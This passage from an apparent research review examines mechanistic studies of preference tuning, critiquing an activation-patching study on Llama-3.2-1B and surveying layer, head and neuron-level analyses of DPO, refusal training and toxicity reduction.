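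The coefficient's negative sign is a separate problem. Chaudhury describes the regression as linking activation distance to reward gain, but a coefficient of −0.18 means that pairs with a larger distance at layer 8 had a smaller gain. Adjustment for other predictors can't explain the sign, because every other coefficient is zero, so the relationship between layer-8 distance and gain was itself negative in these data. Perhaps the two models' activations differ most on texts where the difference has little to do with preference, such as texts in an unfamiliar format. Whatever the cause, the result does not support the idea that a larger change at layer 8 brings a larger improvement.

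The size of the coefficient is also hard to interpret. Chaudhury rescaled each layer's distances to a standard deviation of 1 but only centred the gains, so the coefficient is in units of log-probability. A distance one standard deviation above average predicts a gain 0.18 lower. LASSO shrinks the coefficients it keeps, so the unpenalised slope would be $-(0.18 + \lambda)$. Chaudhury searched values of the penalty $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 10 but doesn't report which one he used, so the slope could be between about −0.18 and −10.18. In another experiment, on layer 9, he reports an average gain of about 160. If the regression used gains on the same scale, even the steepest possible slope is only about 6 per cent of that.

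Chaudhury does not say whether the regression used the gain from one layer, the average over all layers or something else. Patching produces 16 gains for each pair, one per patched layer, while the regression takes a single number per pair. He also fitted a separate linear probe for each layer and cites the probes in his discussion, but he reports no scores for them in the results section.

Even with these details settled, the regression would differ from patching because it explains only why the gain is larger on some pairs than on others. A layer that raised the margin by exactly 10 on every pair would have a large effect in a patching experiment, but LASSO would give it a coefficient of zero because it would explain none of the variation between pairs. The two methods' agreement on layer 8 is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

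### Whether the patch carries the response

In a further experiment, Chaudhury varied which of Instruct's activations he patched into the base model, using those from the preferred response, those from the rejected one, or the difference between the two, which he calls contrastive. The preferred and contrastive activations raised the margin, and the rejected ones lowered it. He concludes that the activations encode a directed reward signal and that the patch does more than transfer general features.

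A simpler explanation is that activations computed on a response contain information about the words of that response. For example, the preferred response to a harmful request might begin "I'm sorry, I can't" and the rejected one "Sure, first you". After a model reads "I'm", its residual stream represents that word and also, increasingly in the later layers, the prediction that "sorry" comes next. If this stream is put into the base model while it scores the word after "Sure", the upper layers receive a representation of "I'm", so they predict "sorry" and give "first" a very low probability. This makes the rejected response less likely and raises the margin.

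Patching activations from the rejected response into the base model's run on the preferred one would have the opposite effect. This matches the pattern Chaudhury found, but it could occur even if the tuned and untuned models were identical. Patching in the base model's own activations on the preferred response would work too.

Whether this happened depends on how he paired sources and targets. If he always patched activations from a response into the base model's run on that same response, both runs would contain the same words, so the patch could not introduce new ones. The experiment with separate sources suggests that at least some patches crossed from one response to another, but he doesn't specify the pairing or explain how he aligned responses of different lengths.

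A direct control would patch in the base model's own activations on the preferred response, using the same procedure. Any gain from that patch would come from the response's content, so only the additional gain from Instruct's activations would count as an effect of tuning. The study did patch the base model into itself, but the description suggests that this replaced activations with identical ones, in which case it could not measure the effect of content.

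### Four components and one very large activation

Chaudhury also tested whether the effect is low-rank, meaning that it uses only a few independent directions. He stacked Instruct's activations at one layer, for all tokens and examples, into a matrix with one row per token. He then applied singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into components and ranks them by how much of its variation each accounts for. He rebuilt the activations from the top four components and patched them into the base model. The average gain was 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full activations.

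The results table lists this layer as layer 9, but the regression selected layer 8. These may be the same layer, counted from 1 in the table and from 0 in the regression. If they are different layers, the paper does not report the rank test for the layer it identifies as dominant.

A larger discrepancy is that the text says the four components contain about 15 per cent of the total variance, while the table gives a variance ratio of 0.986. It would be striking if the patch reproduced the effect with only 15 per cent of the variation in the activations, but if the table is correct, the patch discarded very little of that variation.

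The higher figure is plausible for reasons unrelated to preferences. Language models often develop massive activations, in which a few coordinates of the residual stream become very large at one token, usually the first. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports them in Llama-3.2-1B. On random sequences of five tokens, the MLP in the model's second layer produced values of up to about 400 at the first token, and the residual stream carried them through the middle layers. Since the sequences were meaningless, the effect does not depend on what the text is about.

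One such token can dominate a whole matrix of activations. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that if the first token's vector has squared length $M$, the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ satisfies

$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R ,$$

where $R$ is the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely their directions align with the first token's. The total variation in the matrix, without subtracting an average first, is $M + R$. Take a text in which a single coordinate of 400 gives the first token a squared length of 160,000. If 100 other tokens each have a length of 5, they add only 2,500. The first component then accounts for at least 98.5 per cent of the total, even with $\alpha = 0$. The lengths of the other tokens are invented for illustration, but they show how easily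 a figure like 0.986 could arise.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found this compression in models from several families, mainly between 20% and 85% of the way through the network. Chaudhury's layer 9 is well inside that range. To test the cause, they removed the first MLP's contribution to the opening token in Llama 3 8B. The entropy of the activations, which is low when a few directions dominate, then stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of dropping to 0.02.

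If massive activations explain the 0.986, one of the four components mostly describes the first token. The other three could capture only a small part of what distinguishes the remaining tokens, including which words they are. It would then be odd for the reconstruction to produce the same gain as the full activations, unless the gain depended little on that information. This could be tested by reducing the base model's own activations to four components and patching them back in. If the margin again rose by about 160, compression would be the cause, since no tuned activations would be involved.

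Another limitation is that Chaudhury decomposed Instruct's activations, which mostly reflect what the model learned in pretraining. To find out whether tuning made a low-rank change, he would have had to decompose the difference between Instruct's activations and the base model's on the same texts.

### The size of the effect and the late layers

The margin is a difference of natural logarithms, so a gain of 160 multiplies the preferred response's probability, relative to the rejected one's, by about $10^{70}$. Long responses can produce large numbers, so it is more useful to compare the gain with the gap between Instruct and the base model on the same pairs. The text and tables don't include the margins of the two unpatched models, so the gain could be a tenth of that gap or many times the gap.

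An unrelated training run gives a rough sense of scale. A user's model card on Hugging Face, *llama3.2-1B-dpo-v1*, describes a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct trained further with DPO. In its evaluation set, preferred responses had an average log-probability of about −492, and rejected responses about −449. The card reports a reward margin of 2.86, which is $\beta$ times the increase in the preference margin. If $\beta$ was 0.1, a common setting, DPO raised the preference margin by about 29. The card doesn't identify the dataset, and its responses may differ greatly in length from Chaudhury's. Still, training directly on the preference margin appears to have changed it far less in that run than a single patch did in Chaudhury's experiment.

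Chaudhury reports that patching late layers had little effect. He describes replacing "a single layer's hidden states", which in work with transformers usually means the whole residual stream after a layer. If he patched the whole stream at every token position, the patch after layer 15 should have produced nearly the full gap between the models. Its small effect would then mean that Instruct and the base model had nearly the same margins on the 80 pairs, and that the middle-layer patch pushed the hybrid far beyond both. Suppose their margins were 10 and 12, and a patch at layer 9 gave the hybrid a margin of 170. The extra 158 could not be a preference copied from Instruct, because Instruct does not have one that strong.

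The reverse experiment supports the same conclusion. Patching the base model's full residual stream into Instruct after the last layer should remove nearly the whole gap, so if the patch changed little, the gap was small.

Other kinds of patch would avoid this conclusion. If he copied only what each layer adds to the residual stream, or patched only some token positions, late layers could have small effects even with a large gap between the models. But then one layer's addition, or a few positions, would have to account for a gain of 160. He also writes that he kept all other layers fixed, which probably means that they stayed untuned and recomputed their outputs from the patched values, though it could mean that he held their activations constant. The description is too brief to establish which patch he used, so it is unclear whether the peak in the middle is a property of the tuned model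 or only of the hybrid.

### What remains of the result

Chaudhury notes that the study covers one model family and part of one dataset, and that he tested only linear interventions on single layers. He says other architectures or more varied prompts might give different results. He suggests testing interventions that span several layers, and checking whether the same directions matter in other models or for other traits, such as honesty and sycophancy. In the abstract, he limits the conclusion to "at least for some language models".

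He bases his claim of novelty on the combination of methods. Earlier patching work on RLHF models was exploratory or dealt with particular tasks. He compared a tuned model with its base version across many preference pairs and brought together four results: the two patching directions differed, the effect responded steadily to dose, a few components recovered the effect, and regression selected a single layer. The comparison is useful, and its basic form is easy to repeat with a better-matched pair of models and the missing controls.

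The four results support one another less than this suggests. The regression cannot distinguish layer 8 from its neighbours, and its coefficient has the wrong sign for the paper's explanation. The small effect of reverse patching is hard to reconcile with a bottleneck, and the rank test lacks a comparison with the base model. The strongest evidence is the original observation that patches from Instruct raised the margin most in the middle layers, while noise did not. It suggests a mid-depth effect in one small model, produced by some mixture of SFT and preference tuning.

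## Interventions on layers and heads in other models

Researchers have intervened on the internals of several other tuned models, most of them larger than Llama-3.2-1B. Few of these experiments isolate preference tuning. Some involve DPO or a closely related method, while others involve reinforcement learning against a classifier, SFT, or fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. The experiments also differ in what they copy or remove, so their layer numbers aren't directly comparable.

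### An early test on GPT-2

In an early tutorial, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, copied activations from an RLHF model into the model it was trained from. The original model was a version of the 12-layer GPT-2 small that wrote film reviews, and reinforcement learning trained it to write only negative ones. The reward came from a sentiment classifier, not from comparisons of paired responses, but the training otherwise followed the usual RLHF recipe, including the penalty for drifting from the original model.

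The analysis used a single prompt, "This movie was really", and compared the model's logits (its raw scores for each possible next token) for "bad" and "good". "Bad" was 0.09 behind "good" in the original model and 2.02 ahead after training. The tutorial patched the residual stream entering each layer, one position at a time. Only the patch to the stream entering the last layer, at the last word of the prompt, made the original model more negative. Copying two attention heads from the second-to-last layer also made the original model prefer "bad".

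This effect looks highly localised because the training software had frozen everything except the last two layers. The two networks were identical below those layers, so patching there could not change anything. The position was also predictable, because the model predicts the next word from the stream at the last word. The experiment could show how the change was divided between the two layers, but not where RLHF acts when every layer is free to change.

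### Signed effects before and after DPO

*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* compares the attention part of all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B before and after DPO. The preference is a narrow one, for answers from a supplied passage over what the model learned in pretraining. Each of the 300 questions came with a passage that contradicted that learned knowledge, and the target was the passage's answer. For example, one passage supported Kering as the owner of Arsenal Football Club, while the model's memory favoured Kroenke Sports & Entertainment.

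The score is more involved than a comparison between two tokens. For each token in an answer $y$, the researchers took the token's logit and subtracted the highest logit of any other token. They averaged the result over the answer and then subtracted the average for the remembered answer, $y^-$, from the average for the passage's answer, $y^+$:

$$s(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t}\Big[\ell_t(y_t) - \max_{v \neq y_t}\ell_t(v)\Big], \qquad C = s(y^+) - s(y^-).$$

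Here $\ell_t(v)$ is the logit of token $v$ at position $t$. The signed effect of layer $i$ on a question $x$ is the score of the intact model minus the score after setting that layer's attention output to zero:

$$\Delta_i(x) = C(M;x) - C(M_{i \to 0};x).$$

If the score is 5 with the layer and 7 without it, the effect is −2, so the layer hinders the passage's answer.

Most questions had both helpful and hindering layers. On 283 of the 300 questions, at least one layer helped by more than 0.5 and another hindered by more than 0.5. On the Arsenal question, the starting model answered "Kering", yet layer 1 had an effect of −6.8 and layer 30 an effect of +1.8 (the paper numbers layers from 0).

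Switching off a single head can even change the model's answer. Head 5 of layer 17, just past the middle of the network, hindered the passage's answer by 0.39 on average in the model before DPO. When a passage named Tim Story as the director of the 2001 film *Planet of the Apes*, the intact model contradicted it and named Tim Burton. With the head switched off, the model answered Tim Story. The paper lists ten such reversals, but the researchers picked them by hand from 866 test questions, so they don't show how often this happens.

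The average change of 1.00 after DPO is compatible with both a narrow band and a broad spread. It is the mean of $|\Delta_i^{\mathrm{DPO}}(x) - \Delta_i^{\mathrm{start}}(x)|$ over every combination of layer and question. If four layers had changed by 8 units each and the other 28 had not changed, the result would still be 1.00. Because the mean uses absolute values, a layer whose effect rises by 1 on half of the questions and falls by 1 on the other half has an average change of 1.00, although its mean effect stays the same.

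The eight layers whose mean effect changed sign are better evidence for a spread, because they make up a quarter of the network. But a mean close to zero can change sign after a small shift. Layer 14 had a mean effect of +0.07, yet it helped by more than 0.5 on 40 per cent of the questions and hindered by more than 0.5 on 29 per cent. Of the 32 layers, 23 had effects of that size in both directions, with each direction occurring on at least a tenth of the questions. The labels "supporting" and "opposing" therefore describe a layer's average effect, which may fit few individual questions.

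DPO didn't remove the opposition either. After DPO, 11 layers had a negative mean, and eight of them had a 95 per cent confidence interval entirely below zero. A summary that appears to describe the starting model lists only four such layers, so clear opposition may have become more common.

The two models differ only by one unusual round of DPO. The paper labels the starting model "SFT", but it is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chat model Meta released after its own post-training. The DPO version is a public checkpoint that other researchers had trained to stay faithful to supplied passages. The results therefore describe the effects of specialised DPO on a chat model that had already been post-trained.

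The paper's second pair of models, the SFT and DPO versions of LION-Llama-3-8B, is closer to ordinary preference tuning and was tested on summaries of forum posts. Of the 256 attention heads scanned in each version, 120 had sizeable effects in both directions on at least a tenth of the posts before DPO, and 189 did after. More heads therefore influenced the preferred summary after DPO, which is hard to reconcile with a single bottleneck. However, the scan covered only layers that an earlier step had selected for their strong effects, so it does not show how the change was distributed across the network's layers.

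### Controlling eight heads instead of retraining

A small intervention can produce much of the same behaviour as DPO. The researchers behind these measurements also trained controllers, which adjust the outputs of a few heads while the model's own weights stay frozen. In the question-answering task, a controller adds one learned vector $v_i$ to the output $h_i$ of each selected head, with a strength $\alpha$:

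$$\tilde{h}_i = h_i + \alpha v_i.$$

They used the signed effects to choose the heads. They kept the four layers with the most dependable positive effects and the four with the most dependable negative ones, then measured every head in those layers and selected four of each sign. For Llama-3-8B, the vectors for these eight heads had 1,024 trainable parameters in total, which they fitted on 240 preference pairs with a DPO-style loss. For summaries, they used small low-rank matrices instead of vectors, trained 16 candidate heads separately and kept eight after reviewing their outputs.

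The table gives the results as percentages. "Contains" means the output included the passage's answer, and "exact" means the output was only that answer. For summaries, the figure is how often a language model judge preferred the output to a human-written summary.

| Model and measure | Start | DPO | Controller throughout | Controller on prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, contains | 59.4 | 88.9 | 81.9 | 82.5 |
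| Llama-3-8B, exact | 3.7 | 44.0 | 0.0 | 64.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, contains | 39.3 | 79.3 | 83.0 | 66.8 |
| Qwen2-7B, exact | 0.2 | 3.9 | 16.3 | 25.0 |
| GPT-J-6B, summaries | 44.4 | 62.1 | 61.7 | 52.8 |
| LION-Llama-3-8B, summaries | 71.4 | 84.7 | 79.1 | 82.8 |

"Competitive with DPO" is a fair description of the GPT-J result, where the 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −3.9 to +3.1 percentage points. Elsewhere, whether the description fits depends on the measure. With the controller active throughout, Llama-3-8B often included the passage's answer but never gave it on its own. One output read "Jane Conrad, a social worker and activist" when the target was just the name. The DPO models were public checkpoints with their own training data, so the table does not compare the two methods under equal conditions.

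The choice of heads mattered, but no selection method was best on both models. In a separate comparison on Llama-3-8B, three random sets of eight heads brought the "contains" score to between 62 and 66 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for heads chosen by signed effects and 86 per cent for heads chosen with linear probes. On Qwen2.5-14B, signed effects gave 84 per cent, while probes and one of the random sets each gave 75 per cent. Evidently, several different groups of heads can be used to influence the same preference.

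These results are compatible with the broad reorganisation after DPO. A vector added at eight heads changes the input to every later layer, so even this small intervention can have effects that spread through the network. The controllers show that those heads are sufficient for steering the behaviour, but not that DPO used the same heads, just as successful edits to a fact did not show where GPT-J had stored it.

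Controllers trained on the starting model also improved some DPO models. Adding one to the DPO version of GPT-J raised the preference rate from 62.1 to 68.6 per cent. This suggests that DPO had not already made the controller's change in full, although the gain could also come from strengthening a change that both make.

### Refusal under three training methods

In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) trained base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests. They used ordinary SFT, SFT on responses that begin with reasoning about whether the request is safe, and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), the only preference-tuning method of the three. ORPO is related to DPO but needs no frozen reference model.

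Their patches moved activations between two prompts in the same checkpoint, not between two checkpoints. For each of 256 pairs of prompts, they ran the model on the harmful prompt and replaced the residual stream at one layer with the stream from the harmless prompt. Let $D$ be the logit of the most likely refusal token minus that of the most likely compliance token. The effect of a layer is then

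$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{harmful}}}{D_{\text{harmless}} - D_{\text{harmful}}}.$$

A value of 1 means that the model now treats the harmful prompt as it treats the harmless one.

The effect peaked in late layers in all three models and under all three training methods. In Llama after SFT or ORPO, it was lowest at layer 12 and rose gradually through the later layers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that early layers detect harm and that layers from 16 onward produce the refusal.

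The late peak is weak evidence for this, because a full-stream patch at any layer includes the contributions of all earlier layers. A patch after the last layer that includes the final position of the prompt has an effect of 1 regardless of training. The curve also doesn't show what training changed, since each patch uses activations from a single checkpoint.

The researchers also patched individual heads and MLPs, which avoids the cumulative effect. However, they tested only the five highest-scoring layers of each checkpoint, so components in the early or middle layers had little chance of appearing in the results. Within those layers, the pattern after ORPO differed between models. All the tested components in Gemma had similar effects. In Qwen, one MLP in layer 32 stood out with an effect of 0.48, while the strongest head reached only 0.19. In Llama, the effects were spread over several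 MLPs.

The researchers checked these rankings by recomputing them on random resamples of the prompts. For the ORPO models, the average rank correlation with the original order was 0.87 in Qwen, 0.63 in Llama and 0.39 in Gemma. Gemma's low correlation is consistent with many components mattering about equally. In these experiments, ORPO thus produced one dominant component in one model and a fairly even spread of importance in another, at least among the late layers.

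The differences between SFT and ORPO are harder to attribute. The SFT runs used 16,000 ordinary instructions and 4,000 safety prompts, whereas ORPO used 11,179 examples from the safety dataset, each with a preferred and a rejected response. Nguyen and colleagues describe the training data as matched, but this difference could explain some of the apparent effect of the preference objective.

A steering experiment on Qwen3-8B tested whether the layers with the highest patching effects were also the best places to intervene. The researchers added a direction associated with refusal to the residual stream, either in the five layers where that direction separated harmful from harmless prompts most strongly or in the five layers with the highest patching effects. They then measured how often jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) succeeded.

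After SFT, steering at full strength in the layers with the strongest separation cut the success rate from 32.8 to 5.6 per cent. Steering in the layers with the highest patching effects cut it only from 31.2 to 20.4 per cent. After ORPO, the two choices worked about equally well, cutting the rate from 16.4 to 7.6 per cent and from 18.8 to 8.4 per cent respectively. But the first choice also reduced the ORPO model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from 49.5 to 34.0 per cent, while the second left it almost unchanged.

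So the better place to steer depended on how the model had learned to refuse. Each of these figures comes from a single run, and small differences deserve little weight because when the researchers ran the same Gemma ORPO checkpoint twice under matched conditions, it switched between refusing and complying on 18 of 256 harmless prompts.

### Repairing a narrowly tuned model with 17 heads

An informal experiment that was not peer-reviewed found effects concentrated in a middle band of layers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but it studied narrow fine-tuning rather than preference tuning. The experiment used a model fine-tuned to give bad medical advice with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights. The experimenter ran the tuned and original models on the same prompts and copied activations from the original into the tuned model.

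The search started with 1,008 candidates: every attention head and eight slices of each layer's MLP. It kept the 200 that the LoRA had changed most and scored each on a small set of multiple-choice medical questions. It then added the most effective candidates to a set one at a time, as long as a score on unrelated science questions stayed within a set limit. The final set contained 17 heads, all in layers 12 to 19 of 28. With these heads restored, the model gave safe answers to 27 of 36 new medical questions, compared with 3 before the repair and 30 for the original model.

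The tuned model's bad advice therefore depended on activations in the middle layers. The fine-tuning may have acted elsewhere, because the components that the LoRA changed most were not the ones with the largest effect on behaviour (rank correlation −0.17). The experimenter also did not test whether copying the tuned model's 17 heads into the original would produce the bad advice.

There are other reasons for caution. The repair raised the score on the science questions by 4.3 logits, against 0.2 for a random set of the same size, so the medical gain may partly reflect a general shift towards correct answers. On a Llama model, the search found almost nothing until the experimenter tried 13 settings of the limit on the science score, after which it found 14 components that raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30. The experiment used a single training seed and a few dozen questions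 for each model, so it justifies running a controlled version but little more.

### When training changes how a representation is read

Laubrock found that SFT altered authorship judgements in two models, the clearest case of a change that has no single depth. Post-training lowered d′ on this task by an average of 0.34 across the model families he tested, even though probes could decode authorship from the activations.

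The prompts put the text before the question, so the activations at the text positions can't depend on the question. To answer, the model has to move information about the text to later positions.

Laubrock swapped activations between checkpoints. From mid-depth onward, only activations at positions after the text transferred the change. In earlier layers, activations at the text positions contributed in only one of the two models. SFT had changed how later computation used the representation of the text much more than it had changed the representation itself.

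Attention makes such a change possible. At a question position, a head computes a query, compares it with a key at each earlier position, and collects information mostly from the positions that match best. Suppose two checkpoints represent a text identically, including its word choice and sentence length. If SFT alters an early layer so that the question produces a different query in layer 15, a head there might collect information about sentence length instead of word choice.

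The changed weights would then be in the early layer and the changed head output in layer 15, while the text positions would show no difference at any depth. Patching all positions together would combine these results into one curve, and its peak would not show whether fine-tuning had changed the representation or the way the model reads it.

The depth also varied with the judgement. In a second task, the models had to judge whether statements were true, including some negated ones. Several base models represented the truth almost perfectly but didn't use it in their answers, and post-training corrected this. The weights responsible were in the middle layers, whereas for authorship they were in the early ones. By mid-depth, the correction was again at the positions after the statement. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed in the four models that Laubrock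 traced, strongly in one. If different judgements change at different depths, a preference dataset that mixes helpfulness, safety and style could produce several narrow effects that look broad when averaged.

Some changes from fine-tuning appear to concentrate at particular token positions more than in particular layers, though a change confined to a few positions could still involve many layers. Laubrock cites Minder and colleagues (2026), whose work suggests that much of what chat fine-tuning adds sits at the special tokens that mark conversation turns. He also cites Loos and Eberle (2026), who swapped stored activations between base and fine-tuned models and found that behaviour transferred mainly through those tokens and the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation.

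In a final experiment, Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements about news texts to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages, but on chats it now tended to mistake human messages for AI ones and AI messages for human ones. A probe fitted to news texts in the base model made the same mistake on the chats. The probes' results at the text positions changed little, which suggests that the new examples had mostly taught the model to rely on a feature it already represented and that this feature misled it outside the news.

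## How DPO lowers toxicity, through a few neurons or small shifts everywhere

Researchers have studied DPO's effect on toxic language in more detail than its effect on any other behaviour, down to individual neurons. They applied DPO directly to pretrained models, so the two models in each pair differ only by DPO, unlike most of the pairs above.

### Toxic value vectors in GPT-2 medium

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave the first detailed account. They worked mainly with GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers and 4,096 neurons in each layer's MLP. Each neuron has a key vector $k_i$, which determines how strongly it responds to the residual stream $x$, and a value vector $v_i$, which it writes back into the stream. The output of the whole MLP is

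$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x),$$

where $g$ is the activation function and $m_i$ is the neuron's activation.

To find neurons that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a linear probe on a public set of 561,808 comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. The probe read the last layer's residual stream, averaged over all tokens, and classified 94 per cent of held-out comments correctly. Its weights define a direction in the stream, and they selected the 128 value vectors most closely aligned with that direction. Among the words these vectors promote, they found swear words and insults. The seven examples they list all come from the second half of the network, and the one best aligned with the probe is in layer 19 (counting from 0), at a relative depth of 0.83.

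These vectors can affect the output. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting a multiple of that layer-19 vector from the last layer's residual stream lowered the average toxicity score of GPT-2's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305.

For DPO, the researchers built 24,576 preference pairs without human judges. The prompts were sentences from Wikipedia, and the preferred response was GPT-2's most likely continuation. To produce the rejected response, they pushed GPT-2's activations during generation towards text that the toxicity probe would classify as toxic. Training converged after about 6,700 pairs and lowered the toxicity score to 0.208, but made the model slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

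### An offset built up over many layers

DPO changed the weights very little. All of them, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with their original values. The toxic neurons became less active because the residual stream that reached them had shifted. Just before the MLP in layer 19, this shift, which Lee and colleagues call an offset, ran in much the same direction on every prompt, away from the region where the most toxic neuron activates.

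To find the offset's source, they compared it with the changes in value vectors in earlier layers. Most of these changes pointed the opposite way, increasingly so in the layers closest to layer 19. Together they still produce the offset because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of zero. If a neuron has an activation of −0.1 and DPO moves its value vector by −0.02 along the offset, the neuron's output moves by +0.002.

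In this account, DPO changes the weights of many neurons across the earlier layers, and these changes reduce toxicity through their effect on a few toxic neurons in later layers. The effect would therefore look broad if we compared weights but narrow if we compared the toxic neurons' activations.

Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons in the DPO model by ten. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. So DPO had not removed the model's ability to write toxic text. The result is weaker evidence that DPO worked by making those seven neurons less active, since a tenfold increase may activate them much more strongly than in the original model. Restoring their original activations would be a better test of this.

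The results differed in Llama-2-7B, where an MLP neuron's activation is the product of two terms, one of which acts as a gate. After DPO, both terms were smaller for the most toxic neurons, but the researchers did not find the pattern of opposing changes in earlier value vectors. The effect was also harder to reverse. DPO had lowered the toxicity score from 0.359 to 0.138. Opening as few as eight gates raised it to 0.217, undoing 36 per cent of the reduction, and tripling the other term raised it to 0.244, undoing 48 per cent. It is still unknown what closed the gates, so for this model the account doesn't establish how deep in the network the underlying change lies.

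### The share due to toxic neurons

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), a follow-up co-written by the earlier paper's first author, measured how much of the reduction the toxic neurons explain. Yang, Sondej and colleagues ran DPO on GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. In each model they selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors aligned best with a toxicity probe. They then ran the untuned model with these neurons' activations set to their averages in the DPO model and scored the text it generated.

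The share is the fall in toxicity from this patch divided by the fall from DPO. In GPT-2 medium, the patch lowered the score from 0.545 to 0.465 and DPO lowered it to 0.210, so the toxic neurons account for 0.080 out of 0.335, or 24 per cent. The share was 16.5 per cent in Mistral, 3.1 per cent in Llama and 2.5 per cent in Gemma. A stricter definition counted a neuron as toxic only if the words it promotes most include a toxic one. This left between 3 and 59 neurons per model, and their share was 20 per cent in GPT-2 medium and 2 per cent or less in the other models.

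Toxic neurons make up only 0.26 per cent of GPT-2 medium's 98,304 MLP neurons but produced 24 per cent of the reduction in toxicity. In Llama, they make up 0.06 per cent and produced 3.1 per cent. On average, a toxic neuron therefore contributes far more than other neurons do, although most of the reduction comes from elsewhere.

The percentages also depend on the method. Two earlier workshop versions of the study projected changes in activation onto a toxicity probe instead of scoring patched text. *Ablation Is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* attributes 31.8 per cent of the reduction in toxicity to dampened toxic neurons, while *Toxic Neurons Aren't Enough to Explain DPO* attributes 4.9 per cent. All the estimates leave most of the reduction unexplained, but none is precise enough to treat as a fixed property of DPO.

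### Four groups of neurons

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues calculated how much each neuron's output had moved along the probe direction. With $w$ as that direction, scaled to length 1, the reduction due to neuron $i$ is

$$\Delta_i = \left(m_i^{\text{pre}} v_i^{\text{pre}} - m_i^{\text{DPO}} v_i^{\text{DPO}}\right) \cdot w .$$

A positive $\Delta_i$ means that the neuron writes less in the toxic direction after DPO. Only 52 to 58 per cent of neurons had a positive $\Delta_i$. The others moved towards toxicity, but the model became less toxic because the reductions outweighed the increases.

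The researchers divided the neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$ by the direction of the value vector and the sign of the original activation:

- Toxic direction, positive activation: the neuron promotes toxicity, and DPO lowers its activation. These are the neurons that the first account focused on.
- Toxic direction, negative activation: the neuron already works against toxicity, and DPO makes its activation more negative.
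- Opposite direction, positive activation: the neuron works against toxicity, and DPO raises its activation.
- Opposite direction, negative activation: the neuron promotes toxicity slightly, because two negatives multiply to a positive. DPO raises its activation towards zero.

In the three larger models, each group contained between 20 and 30 per cent of these neurons. In GPT-2 medium, where 87 per cent of all MLP neurons have negative activations, the two negative groups together contained 90 per cent of them.

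The researchers then patched the groups into the untuned model one after another. The table gives the resulting fall in toxicity as a percentage of the fall DPO produced, calculated from their scores.

| Neurons patched | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 most toxic-aligned | 23.9 | 3.1 | 2.5 | 16.5 |
| Toxic direction, positive | 41.2 | 3.1 | 7.4 | 1.6 |
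| Adding opposite direction, negative | 98.2 | 12.2 | 62.1 | 63.3 |
| Adding toxic direction, negative | 104.8 | 41.2 | 74.5 | 85.1 |
| Adding opposite direction, positive | 121.2 | 85.5 | 93.8 | 116.8 |

(An appendix to the preprint gives Mistral's score after DPO as 0.221 instead of 0.191, which would raise its percentages by about a tenth.)

The groups' contributions do not simply add up. In Mistral, the group with toxic value vectors and positive activations contains about 71,000 neurons, yet patching it had a tenth of the effect of patching the 256 most toxic-aligned neurons. The researchers added the groups in only one order, so the increase at each step can't be attributed to the newly added group alone.

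### How small shifts add up

A neuron's effect on the output depends on how much its activation changes and how far its value vector points along the relevant direction. Suppose a model has 100,000 neurons, each value vector has a component of 0.05 along the toxicity direction, positive or negative, and DPO changes each activation by 0.001. A single neuron then changes the residual stream along that direction by 0.00005, which would be very hard to notice.

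If every neuron moved against toxicity, the total change would be −5. If 52,000 moved against it and 48,000 towards it, the difference of 4,000 neurons would give a total of −0.2, the same as one strongly toxic neuron (with a component of 1) whose activation falls by 0.2. If each neuron moved in a random direction, the total would typically be about 0.016 in either direction, so chance would rarely produce a change of −0.2.

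Yang and colleagues showed that small coordinated shifts can reduce toxicity in real models. Without using any DPO weights or activations, they changed the activations of 55 per cent of neurons by 1 per cent each, always in the direction that reduces toxicity. Llama's toxicity score fell to 0.241, the same as after DPO, and the other three models scored below their DPO versions. However, the edited models' continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text.

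Simple addition does not explain everything, though. The preprint of the same title (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) includes a run that changed half of the neurons by 5 per cent. This should have pushed about 4.5 times as hard, but it reduced toxicity less in all four models.

The numerical example also shows a weakness in the test of the four groups. Patching only the 52,000 neurons that moved against toxicity would produce a change of −2.6, thirteen times DPO's total. Even if DPO had moved neurons at random, about half would have moved against toxicity, and patching only those would produce −2.5. The groups' ability to match DPO therefore shows that widespread small shifts can reduce toxicity, but DPO's own effect is the net result after opposing shifts cancel. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe (at most 0.004) and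 describe the shifts as largely random. They suggest that the patch exceeded DPO in some models because it left out the neurons that moved towards toxicity.

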